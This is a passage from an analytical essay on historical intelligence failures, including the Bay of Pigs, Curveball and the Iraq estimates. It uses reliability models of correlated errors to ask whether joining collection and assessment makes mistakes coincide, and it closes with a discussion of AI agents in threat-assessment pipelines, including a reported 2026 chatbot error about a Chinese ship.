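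The analysts were writing about Cuba anyway, and a national estimate of December 1960 found Castro firmly in control. In March 1961 Sherman Kent, who by then headed the CIA's estimates office, wrote that Castro's position was likely to grow stronger. The officers briefing President Kennedy were more hopeful. Kennedy also believed that if the landing failed, the exiles could escape to the Escambray mountains and fight on as guerrillas. That had been plausible when the plan was to land at Trinidad, at the foot of the mountains, but the planners had since moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, about 80 miles away across swamps.

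One outside body, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), reviewed the Trinidad version of the plan and gave it a "fair" chance of success. The general who led the review later explained that by "fair" he had meant odds of about three to one against, a figure Kennedy never heard.

Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's inspector general, concluded in October 1961 that before the Bay of Pigs landing the agency had collected too little intelligence about Castro's strength and had misjudged what it did have. He also objected that the officers who interpreted the intelligence for the operation were deeply involved in it. Richard Bissell's staff, who had run the operation, replied that the landing failed because Kennedy had cancelled an air strike, and some colleagues thought Kirkpatrick was acting on a grudge. The cancellation may have mattered a great deal, but 1,400 men could not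 have held out for long against Castro's army and militia unless many Cubans joined them, and the analysts could have helped judge whether that was likely.

The Bay of Pigs is strong evidence that people should not be the only judges of their own plan, but this is a narrower point than the case against combining collection and judgment. Bissell wanted the operation to go ahead, whereas Aman's officers had no reason to want their theory about Egypt to be true. The case also shows a weakness in formal separation, because the CIA had separate analysts but one official could exclude them by declaring the matter too secret to share.

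### Iraq and the source called Curveball

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint judgment on Iraq, called a National Intelligence Estimate. They stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons, and most judged with moderate confidence that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles and no revived programme. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), also known as the Silberman-Robb report after the commission's chairmen, is the fullest account of how the agencies got this wrong.

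Much of the biological case came from Rafid Ahmed Alwan, an Iraqi chemical engineer who arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He told Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, about germ-weapon plants mounted on vehicles. According to a National Security Archive briefing, the BND passed his reports to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which passed them to the CIA. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA sent out almost 100 reports from Alwan, code-named Curveball.

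The DIA's human intelligence branch did not try to find out whether Curveball was telling the truth. Its officials told the commission that they were only a "conduit" and that checking the source was the analysts' job. But analysts can only check whether a story is consistent and technically possible, and Curveball's was both. Somebody had to investigate the man himself to find out whether he had been where he claimed, and the Germans would not let the Americans question him.

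There were several warnings:

- In May 2000 an American official met Curveball for a medical test. He had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none.
- In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route his mobile laboratories supposedly took. Analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites.
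- In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it believed much of his story but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.
- That autumn a German representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator, and warned that his service would deny having said so.

CIA operations officers, who were used to dealing with informants, took the doubts seriously. At a heated meeting on 19 December 2002, one of their managers argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball. A weapons analyst answered that his reports were detailed, accurate and supported by another source. The official who had called the meeting looked to the analyst for answers and played down the objections in his draft summary the next day. Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the United Nations on 5 February 2003.

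Officials still dispute who knew what by then. The division chief says he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, before the speech. In a written statement, McLaughlin denied knowing that any of the material came from a likely fabricator. German officials later told the Los Angeles Times (*How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*) that they had warned the Americans that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them. The German officials had their own reputation to protect, and in December 2002 their service had agreed to let the Americans use his information publicly as long as they protected the source.

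After the war, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the secret work began. He also claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at one of the plants in 1998, but travel records showed that he was abroad then. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

Dividing the roles helped because some officers had no stake in the analysts' theory, and they came close to exposing the fraud. It also hurt because it let each organisation assume that checking the source was somebody else's job. When the two sides finally argued about the source, the CIA's managers treated his truthfulness as a question for the analysts, who had never met him.

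### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear case rested largely on aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy in 2001. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were for artillery rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

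An army centre regarded as the national authority on conventional weapons wrongly said the tubes were highly unlikely to be for rockets, and its judgment made the CIA more confident. The centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's existing rockets. The Department of Energy had published them in August 2001, but the analysts say they never received the report. When information stays inside the unit that holds it, intelligence officers call the problem stovepiping.

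A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. In early September 2002 the CIA rejected the request because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. Zeira had reasoned similarly about the listening devices in 1973. The American collectors worked in a different part of the government from most of the people debating the tubes, but a confident assessor could still stop them from seeking particular evidence.

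The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) agreed with the Department of Energy about the tubes. INR also dissented from the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and saw at most a limited effort. But the Department of Energy accepted that judgment because of other evidence, including reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. One of its analysts later told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise.

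INR also doubted the documents behind the Niger story and told the other agencies so in October 2002. The CIA did not examine them properly for months. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies, its experts saw at once that the documents were forgeries. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

INR runs no spies or satellites, so its success is some evidence for keeping assessment separate from collection. But it is only one success, and INR did not dissent from the judgments that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons.

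### How separate agencies came to agree

American analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and they were determined not to be fooled again. By 2002 they treated missing evidence as proof of Iraqi concealment. In twelve years the agencies produced no paper considering whether Saddam Hussein might have destroyed his weapons to escape sanctions. A senior intelligence officer told the commission it would have been very hard to publish the idea even as an exercise.

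The collectors came to share the assumption too. The WMD Commission found that they often received requests designed to confirm the prevailing view. Before the war, several human sources said that Iraq had no such weapons, and officers tended to dismiss them as part of the deception. The agencies were formally separate, but collectors picked up the assessors' beliefs from the requests they were given, much as they had at the KGB.

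Agencies also counted the same evidence more than once. The estimate attributed its claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources, but apart from Curveball, who supplied roughly 100 reports, there were only three, who supplied one report each. The DIA had already identified one of the three as a fabricator but had neglected to withdraw his report. Analysts working on chemical weapons then became more confident because of the case for biological weapons, so a mistake about one informant made two apparently separate judgments look stronger.

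In one instance, the division between collectors and analysts helped cause the error. Analysts thought that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons partly because satellite images from March 2002 onwards showed more tanker trucks at suspicious sites. The United States had begun photographing many more of those sites at the same time. The analysts did not know how much the coverage had changed, though they might have been told in a single well-run organisation, so they may have mistaken the increase in photographs for an increase in Iraqi activity.

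In the *Analysis* chapter of its report, the commission praised separate analytical units for encouraging competing views, and it did not conclude that the agencies should merge. But it complained that analysts often did not know what their counterparts were doing or understand how collection worked. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the judgments, but its mandate did not cover how policymakers used them.

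### What the inquiries said about checking sources

The commission wanted collectors to take responsibility for checking whether their informants had the access they claimed, what motivated them, and whether a hostile service controlled them. It also wanted agencies to recall false reports and trace which later papers had relied on them. In 2005 the agencies still had no electronic way to do this.

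Britain separated collection from judgment more cleanly, but that did not protect it either. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led the British inquiry, which reported in July 2004. He found that the Joint Intelligence Committee had generally represented the original intelligence correctly, but the intelligence itself was flawed. Of the five main MI6 sources on Iraq's weapons, one had passed on hearsay on some subjects, another had relied on a sub-source whose reports were open to doubt, and MI6 had withdrawn the reports of a third. The two sources who still seemed reliable had given less alarming reports than the others.

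Butler blamed long chains between the original informant and MI6, questions that went beyond what agents normally knew about, and a shortage of sources that made officers too willing to trust untested ones. Like Davies, he also thought MI6 had weakened its internal checking.

A separate assessor needs access to the evidence in order to be useful. In September 2002 MI6 received a report from a new source that Iraq had stepped up production of chemical and biological agents. The service's chief told the prime minister about it, but the Defence Intelligence specialists best able to judge it were not allowed to see it, on grounds of secrecy. MI6 withdrew the report in July 2003. In 1961, secrecy had likewise kept the CIA's independent experts from the evidence that most needed checking.

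| Case | Who collected | Who analysed | Who judged | What broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation RYAN, 1980s | KGB and GRU stations, with East German help | KGB headquarters, partly by computer | KGB chiefs and the Politburo | Headquarters asked for signs of an attack it already expected, and nobody challenged its reading of them |
| Bay of Pigs, 1961 | CIA operations officers | The same officers, without the CIA's analysts | The CIA's leaders, with a military review by the Joint Chiefs | The planners judged their own plan, and secrecy excluded better-informed people |
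| Iraq, 2002–03 | German intelligence through the DIA, the CIA, and the satellite and signals agencies | The CIA, the DIA, an army centre, the Energy Department and INR | The agencies jointly, in a national estimate | The agencies shared an assumption, left source checking to one another, and gave dissent too little weight |

### The trouble with studying failures

These cases are famous because they went wrong, which limits what they can show about the effect of structure. If eight out of ten well-known failures came from services that combined collection and judgment, but eight out of ten successes did too, the structure would have made no difference. Nobody has a reliable count of the successes. Governments appoint commissions and release documents after disasters, but a correct warning often stays secret, or leads to precautions that prevent the event and so looks like a false alarm.

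Studying only failures also makes dissenters look more reliable than they are. After any failure, investigators can find someone who was right and whom the leaders ignored. People also dissent before successes, but they turn out to be wrong and nobody looks for them. Many of Aman's officers expected war in May 1973, and it did not come. Giving every dissenter more influence would have produced more false alarms as well as more timely warnings, and we cannot learn the proportion by studying only disasters.

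Even deciding what counts as a failure can be hard. In September 1962 the CIA's estimators judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. A month later the agency's photo-interpreters found them there, in time for Kennedy to respond. The same agency, which had both collectors and analysts, made the error and corrected it.

The WMD Commission was aware of the problem and called hindsight an occupational hazard. It also studied Libya, where it found that the agencies had done better, and it credited much of their success to collection that several of them carried out together. That counts a little against separation, at least between different kinds of collectors.

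Comparisons within a single case are more informative, because the country, the period and most of the organisations stay the same. The 2002 estimate was wrong about Iraq's biological, chemical and nuclear weapons but right that Iraq was deploying missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed. The same divided system produced all of these judgments, so its structure alone cannot explain why some were right and others wrong. The tubes allow an even closer comparison, because the CIA, the army centre, the Energy Department and INR all assessed the same objects. The Energy Department, which had the leading nuclear experts, and INR, which had no collectors of its own, made the stronger case. Expertise may explain that result just as well as independence does.

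## Why would joining the roles make errors coincide?

Past failures suggest how structure could matter, though they can't show how much. At least four mechanisms can make errors coincide when one body controls collection, analysis and assessment, and some of them also work between separate agencies.

### How one mistake spreads

An assessor who believes something asks for evidence about it, which determines where collectors look and therefore most of what they find. KGB headquarters received the signs of attack it had asked for, while Zeira, certain of his view, kept the listening devices off. In both cases, new material was unlikely to correct the belief.

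Early filtering does similar damage to reports that do come in. No service can pass on everything it collects, so somebody has to choose. A report that contradicts the prevailing theory looks like an error or a deception to an officer who accepts that theory. Discarding it may well be reasonable, since most odd reports are wrong. But ten weak reports that point the same way might together justify a warning, and nobody will notice the pattern if officers discard each one as it arrives. The assessor then sees few contradictions in the file and can't tell whether few came in or officers discarded the rest.

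Collectors also tend to grade their own sources. They may grade generously because they recruited these people, took risks for them, and gain credit when ministers value the reports. Outsiders have less reason to be generous but often know too little to grade the sources. The Iraq Inquiry, which examined Britain's part in the 2003 war, records that readers were not fully aware of key informants' access and background, and so could not take the informants' motives into account. If the only grade comes from the collector, a mistake in it affects every judgment that relies on the source.

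Finally, there may be nobody outside who can object. A useful objector needs the evidence and enough standing to make a decision-maker listen. Digli had the standing of a department head in 1973, but he could reach decision-makers only through Zeira. The British specialists who could have judged MI6's late report on Iraqi chemical weapons never saw it. MI6 withdrew the report in July 2003, but Tony Blair and his defence secretary learned of the withdrawal as a result of Lord Butler's inquiry, which reported a year later, according to *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, a section of the Iraq Inquiry's report.

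### Three checks that each miss one case in ten

Suppose a listener, an analyst and an assessor each miss one in ten dangerous shipments. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given dangerous shipment is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that 30 percent of each person's misses have a cause that defeats all three at once, such as a lying informant whom they all believe. Engineers handle this with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which the nuclear industry and others use for backup equipment. In their lecture slides, Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat attribute its dominance to its place in the international safety standard IEC 61508. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that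 come from a shared cause. If each of *n* checks misses a proportion *p* of cases, then approximately:

P(all miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.1, β = 0.3 and three checks, the probability that all three err together is 0.03 + 0.07³, or about 3 percent, which is about thirty times the probability if the checks were independent.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | All three checks miss |
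|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.0% |
| 100% | 10% |

Nearly all of the 3 percent comes from the shared part, so only removing the common cause lowers it much. Adding a fourth or tenth check leaves the figure at 3 percent, and so does training each person until all the unshared mistakes disappear.

A β of 30 percent is high by engineering standards. The checklist in IEC 61508 gives values between 1 and 10 percent for sensors, and an older checklist that Humphreys proposed in 1987 reaches 30 percent only when the equipment gets the worst grade on every item. But these checklists are designed for machinery, so they are little help in estimating β for analysts who read the same files.

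The formula assumes that every check has the same miss rate, that the remaining misses are independent, and that a shared cause always defeats every check. The last assumption is often too pessimistic. For example, Curveball convinced the CIA's weapons analysts but not some of its operations officers.

One definition of a common cause that Rausand and Lundteigen cite excludes cascades, in which one failure causes the next. Under that definition, a lying informant whom everyone believes is a common cause, but an assessor whose mistake leads collectors to stop looking has started a cascade. The beta-factor model doesn't describe how a cascade develops.

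### How many judges is a panel worth?

A different formula applies when several judges each estimate a quantity, such as the number of missiles at a base, and a reader averages their answers. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, take it from work by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler in 1985. It converts *n* judges whose errors are correlated into the number of independent judges who would do equally well:

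effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two judges. It is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together exactly.

The formula follows from how much averaging reduces error. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of *n* independent judges has an error variance of σ²/*n*. A positive correlation ρ between their errors raises that to σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*, and dividing σ² by this gives the effective number of judges. Three judges with ρ = 0.2 are equivalent to 3/1.4, or about 2.1, independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most five independent judges.

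This assumes that the judges are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the judges share no bias. If they all always overestimate the number of missiles by ten, the error will remain after averaging and will not show up in ρ.

The two formulas can make the same amount of dependence look very different. In the example where 30 percent of misses had a common cause, the correlation between any two people's misses is about 0.28. By the second formula, the three people are worth about 1.9 independent judges. That sounds like a modest loss, but the chance that all three miss has risen thirtyfold. The effective number of judges describes the typical error of an average, while a warning system exists mainly to prevent the rare case that everybody gets wrong.

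Experts often agree closely. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly page sales from the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. If their errors had been as correlated as their forecasts, all thirteen together would have provided about as much information as 1.6 independent forecasters. In economic modelling, the correlations between experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.96.

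These figures probably overstate the problem, because they measure how closely forecasts match each other, not the truth. Two perfect forecasters would agree completely and make no errors. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared experts' forecasts with the real outcomes and found only modest dependence between experts.

Broomell and Budescu also asked where the agreement comes from. In their model, each expert takes a weighted average of the same clues and adds some random error. Agreement depends heavily on how correlated the clues are. When the clues largely repeat one another, experts who weigh them quite differently still reach similar answers. In the cargo case, everything about the contents came from one man, so even an independent-minded second analyst with the same file would have added little. Careless experts also agree less, because their random errors differ, so a low correlation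 between experts' answers is not always a good sign.

### A feedback loop in police records

Both formulas treat the evidence as fixed, but with joined roles the assessment also affects what evidence is collected. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) mathematically analyzes such a loop in software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police patrols. The software sends patrols where there are many records, and the crimes that officers discover there become new records.

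In the simplest version, one officer covers two areas, A and B. The software holds *n*_A records from A and *n*_B from B. Each day:

1. The software sends the officer to A with probability *n*_A / (*n*_A + *n*_B), and otherwise to B.
2. In A, the officer finds a crime with probability λ_A. In B, the probability is λ_B.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds one record for that area.

The aim is to patrol each area in proportion to its crime, so A should get a share of λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). But the chance that the next new record comes from A is

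λ_A *n*_A / (λ_A *n*_A + λ_B *n*_B)

which also depends on how many records A already has. If crime is equally common in both areas, λ cancels out and only the old records matter. An area that starts with 60 records out of 100 by pure accident will, on average, go on receiving 60 percent of the patrols. The software never learns that the areas are alike. If the rates differ even slightly, the result is worse. With a rate of 10 percent in one area and 11 percent in the other, the software eventually sends every patrol to the second.

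Suppose a patrol finds a crime 60 percent of the time in area A and 40 percent of the time in area B, so A should get 60 percent of the patrols. Each area starts with ten records, and the software updates the shares after every hundred patrols. The table shows the expected numbers.

| Patrols so far | Records from A | Records from B | Share of patrols going to A | Same share with the correction below |
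|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 40 | 30 | 57% | 56% |
| 200 | 74 | 47 | 61% | 57% |
| 400 | 149 | 77 | 66% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 398 | 151 | 73% | 59% |

Without the correction, A's share exceeds the correct value before the two-hundredth patrol and keeps rising towards 100 percent. An inspector who checked all 549 records in this run would find that every one is true, because the error lies in which crimes the police had a chance to see.

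Ensign and colleagues ran a similar simulation with data from Oakland, California. They took the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents (609 and 379) and used health surveys to estimate drug use in each. On those estimates, the first area should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols. In the simulation it ended up with all of them, even though old records gradually expired.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because people call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. When the software gives reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the equation for the Oakland areas settles at about 60 percent instead of 100, which is much more accurate but still wrong. Intelligence services also receive some information they did not ask for, from defectors, allies and other agencies.

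Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards records in proportion to the attention each area gets. If 90 percent of patrols go to A, the software discards 90 percent of the crimes officers discover in A and 10 percent of those they discover in B. Let *s* be A's share of the patrols. New records from A then arrive at a rate of *s*(1 − *s*)λ_A, and those from B at (1 − *s*)*s*λ_B. The patrol shares cancel, so the records come to reflect the true crime rates. When the researchers applied the same filter to the data going into a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, its predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the right value.

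The same program can choose where to look, interpret what it finds, and still make this correction, provided it records how hard it looked in each place. American analysts had no such record when they counted tanker trucks at Iraqi sites in 2002. But reweighting can't recover evidence from a place where nobody looked, such as the Egyptian telephone lines while the taps were off.

The model leaves out other difficulties of real intelligence work. It assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues say their solution might fail without that assumption. The model has no false records, and nobody in it tries to mislead the police.

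### What a split would change

Putting collection and assessment in different organisations helps most with biased source-grading and the lack of anyone to object. An outside checker has less reason to protect a source, and an outside assessor can go to the minister without asking the collector's permission. But both need access to the evidence, because a checker who doesn't know who the informant is can only give an uninformed grade.

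How much separating the roles helps with early filtering depends on what the collectors pass to the assessors. Assessors who receive raw reports can notice contradictions that the collectors dismissed. If they receive only summaries, the collectors have already filtered the evidence.

Tasking is harder to protect, because separate collectors still need to know what to look for. If the assessors write the requests, the requests will reflect their theory, as happened between American agencies before the Iraq war. To limit that theory's influence, collectors would need to direct some of their capacity themselves, or follow a rule that reserves some of it for places the assessors consider unimportant.

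Even completely separate roles can share a source or an assumption. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work. Each program gave correct results on more than 99 percent of a million tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if the failures were independent, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

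The students had no common boss, and nobody's conclusions affected what anyone else saw, but they found the same parts of the problem hard. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. The researchers did not attribute the shared mistakes to the written instructions, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. Students at different universities also made the same mistakes.

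Humphreys's checklist for machinery supports the same conclusion. A system with the worst grade on every item has a β of 0.30. Improving only the separation grade, from worst to best, lowers β to about 0.25. Giving the system the best grade on every item, including how similar the components are and how well people train and test, lowers β to 0.001. The weights are expert guesses about equipment, so the exact figures don't apply to intelligence, but the engineers who use such lists don't expect separation alone to be enough.

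Checks can still be useful when they share some of their failures. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the radar experiment with 48 AI-written programs. They counted 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Even so, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of programming problems. They found that three-way voting achieved 43 percent of the improvement possible with independent failures, and less than 30 percent when one model had written all three programs.

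## Do AI systems that assess threats join the three roles?

Older software for open-source intelligence kept the roles apart almost by accident. One tool copied web pages, another filtered them by keyword, another picked out the names of people and companies, and an analyst read what was left and wrote the judgment. The tools were predictable but inflexible. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies, describes how language models changed this. An agent can now write the searches, run them through half a dozen specialised tools, combine the results and draft the report in one continuous loop.

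Such a system can therefore join all three roles. How much that matters depends on who else handles the material and whether anyone can later recover what the system left out.

### From a question to a report

Suppose an agency asks an agent whether the freighter with the forty drums is carrying chemicals for a weapon, and lets it search 40,000 documents. (The numbers here are invented.)

The agent begins by turning the question into searches. It might write eight searches about the ship, the company named in the shipping papers and the ingredients of blister agents. Software can log each search, so a later reader can see what the agent looked for. But the log won't include searches the agent didn't write, so if it didn't check for dye works near the port of arrival, the reader has to think of that without help.

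For each search, the retrieval software returns the fifty passages that match best. Removing duplicates leaves perhaps 250 passages, and the agent never sees the rest of the collection. Someone could repeat the searches later and read further down the lists, but only if the agency has kept the collection as it was that day. Documents the agent had no permission to open are a harder problem, because the results may give no sign that they exist.

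The agent can't use 250 passages well, so a ranking program scores them and passes on the twenty with the highest scores. The scores usually measure how relevant a passage is, not whether its source is honest. If ten news sites repeat the same story, they can take up half of the twenty places. A reader can easily recover the other 230 passages if the software saves the whole ranked list, but nobody can tell what was left out if it saves only the twenty.

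The agent then condenses the twenty passages into a page, and at this step it most easily loses provenance, the record of where each claim came from. "The informant heard this from the freight agent" becomes "an informant reports", and a few lines later the summary treats the informant and the intercepted call as two separate sources. The original passages still exist, so links from each sentence to its passage would let a reader correct such errors, but a reader of a fluent summary has little reason to open them. In a long run, the software may also replace the agent's earlier material with a summary to save space, and the agent, like the reader, then works from a summary.

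Next, the model produces a judgment, for example that the cargo is probably meant for a weapons programme. The output leaves out the other conclusions the model might have reached. An operator can recover some of them by asking the same question several times and seeing how often the answer changes. Many models also write out their reasoning, but this text is not a reliable record of what determined the answer.

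Finally, the model puts the judgment into the agency's standard format. The resulting report usually leaves out the failed searches and the second-best explanation, and it may not show that a machine did the work. A reader who has only the report can't recover this information.

Human officers and analysts lose information at the same points and often keep a poorer record. Nobody can fully reconstruct why an officer threw away ten unusual reports, but software can easily save every search and ranked list. An AI agent's work could therefore be easier to audit than an analyst's if agencies keep the logs and let reviewers see them. They may not do so, and Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions effectively insulate their decisions from oversight.

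Researchers have also rarely measured how often errors get through the whole pipeline. Palmieri and colleagues found that most studies concentrate on collection and analysis, and far fewer on verification, reporting and decision support. More than twenty of the studies raise concerns about hallucination, in which a model presents something false or unsupported as fact, but only one measured its rate from start to finish in an open-source intelligence system. That study found a rate of 4 percent, under favourable conditions that other researchers can't reproduce.

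Two tests show how much the choice of test matters. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, GPT-4o scored 91 percent and thirty human experts averaged 72, but that result is not good evidence about whole pipelines. Another test copied an analyst's real work of sorting through a stream of reports, searching further and drafting an assessment. No model described complex attackers or wrote a report to a standard that analysts would accept. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models are much stronger, so this second result may not hold today.

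The review also found that researchers had tested agents only when nobody was trying to deceive them. This is a serious omission for intelligence work, where opponents plant false stories, as the Arab side did in 1973.

### One model, one operator or one supplier

An agency can separate the steps in its software and still leave the roles joined somewhere else.

In the simplest arrangement, one model searches for passages, ranks them and judges the threat. If it has never learned that a certain trade name refers to an ingredient of a blister agent, it won't search for the name, will give too low a rank to passages that contain it, and will miss its significance when judging. Using a separate copy of the model for each step, with separate instructions, leaves the same gap in every copy.

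An agency could instead use a different model for each step but put one person in charge of all of them. That person would word the question, choose which documents to attach, decide when the answer is good enough and send out the report. Zeira had this kind of control in 1973, when he kept the listening devices off because he was certain of his own judgment. Using several models would give such an operator more opinions, but the operator would not have to pass on the ones that disagree.

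A supplier's platform can also join the roles. Two agencies may have their own analysts and different models but search their data through one company's software. If the company changes how the software ranks results, the evidence shown to both agencies will change at the same time. They may then reach the same mistaken conclusion and treat their agreement as confirmation.

A supplier may also learn what its customers are looking for. Palmieri and colleagues cite studies that object to using commercial cloud services for sensitive work because every query passes through another company's computers. Some of these studies recommend running freely available models on an agency's own machines. They recommend this for secrecy, but it would also let the agency control when its models change.

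American policy treats dependence on suppliers mainly as a risk to supply. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and told agencies to buy advanced models from several. It also told them to ensure that no company could disable a system they depend on, or materially modify it, without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule could catch an unannounced change in ranking if someone recognised the change as material.

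### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The interception did not go ahead. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

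The report came from an analyst at US Special Operations Command, who had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. That intelligence had originated with the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot drew on public sources as well as classified intercepts, and got the cargo wrong. The analyst went back to AI a second time to put the answer into the usual format of an intelligence report, then sent it out.

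CNN's account rests on anonymous sources, and not all of them vouched for every detail. According to the long extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four people described the plan to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were in the air. Only one called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Some retellings are less precise. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), for example, attributes the boarding party and the aircraft to all four.

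The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN (Schuler, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, 2026). U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond either (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). Coverage over the next few days included no official confirmation or denial.

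CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was commercial or built for the government, though a former senior official said the two are not necessarily very different. The published accounts don't show whether the same system did both jobs, or whether anyone reviewed the report before it went out.

They also leave open what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It might have retrieved records about another ship, misread an entry in the manifest or produced a detail that appeared in none of its material. Better search might have prevented the first mistake, and a specialist in cargo documents might have prevented the second. Links from claims to documents would have helped expose the third. If the system kept logs, investigators could probably find out which mistake occurred.

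The case only partly joined the three roles. Other people had obtained the manifest and intercepted the signals. The chatbot combined the manifest with intercepts and public sources, interpreted them and reached a conclusion. One analyst controlled the process from the query to the finished report, so one person and apparently one model handled both analysis and assessment, along with the part of collection that consists of choosing what to look at. Nothing in CNN's account suggests that the system generated requests for new intelligence, so there was no feedback loop like the one that misled the KGB.

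The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. People know that a chatbot's answer may be wrong. But military readers trust a report in the standard format because earlier ones usually came from people who had checked their sources. The new report looked the same whether or not anyone had checked its sources.

The officials who stopped the operation had access to the underlying intelligence and enough authority to be heard, both of which an outside checker needs, but they were nearly too late. The case is good evidence that a chatbot's error can go uncaught until just before armed action. It gives no reason to think such errors are more common with AI, since a correct report would not have made the news, and analysts without chatbots misjudged Iraq's aluminium tubes.

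### What agencies do and what they hope to do

Officials have talked far more about adopting AI than about how their analysts use it. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force, in which AI would support decisions from campaign planning to the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it). He also promised to remove bureaucratic barriers. Schuler notes that the strategy includes a plan to turn intelligence into military capability faster. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations were using different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

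The Maven Smart System is among the best-known systems in use. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to use software to find objects in drone video. The version built by Palantir combines detections and other data on one screen, where staff can review possible targets and pass them on for a decision. NATO bought its own version in 2025.

Maven can keep the steps separate. An image-recognition model labels something as a tank, a soldier checks the image, and a commander decides what to do. Figures that Bloomberg reported in 2024 show the value of the soldier's check. Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, whose rate fell below 30 percent in snow. Current software may well do better. But the check only works if the soldier examines the image instead of simply accepting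 the label. Everyone involved also still relies on one supplier's platform to show them the evidence.

The CIA has built a narrower tool called Osiris. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that thousands of analysts across the American agencies were using it to produce annotated summaries of public and commercially available information, and that they could ask it follow-up questions. Osiris combined searching for material with the first reading of it, but it did not work on classified intelligence. An analyst still had to compare its output with the classified sources, as the chatbot did in the ship case, and write the assessment.

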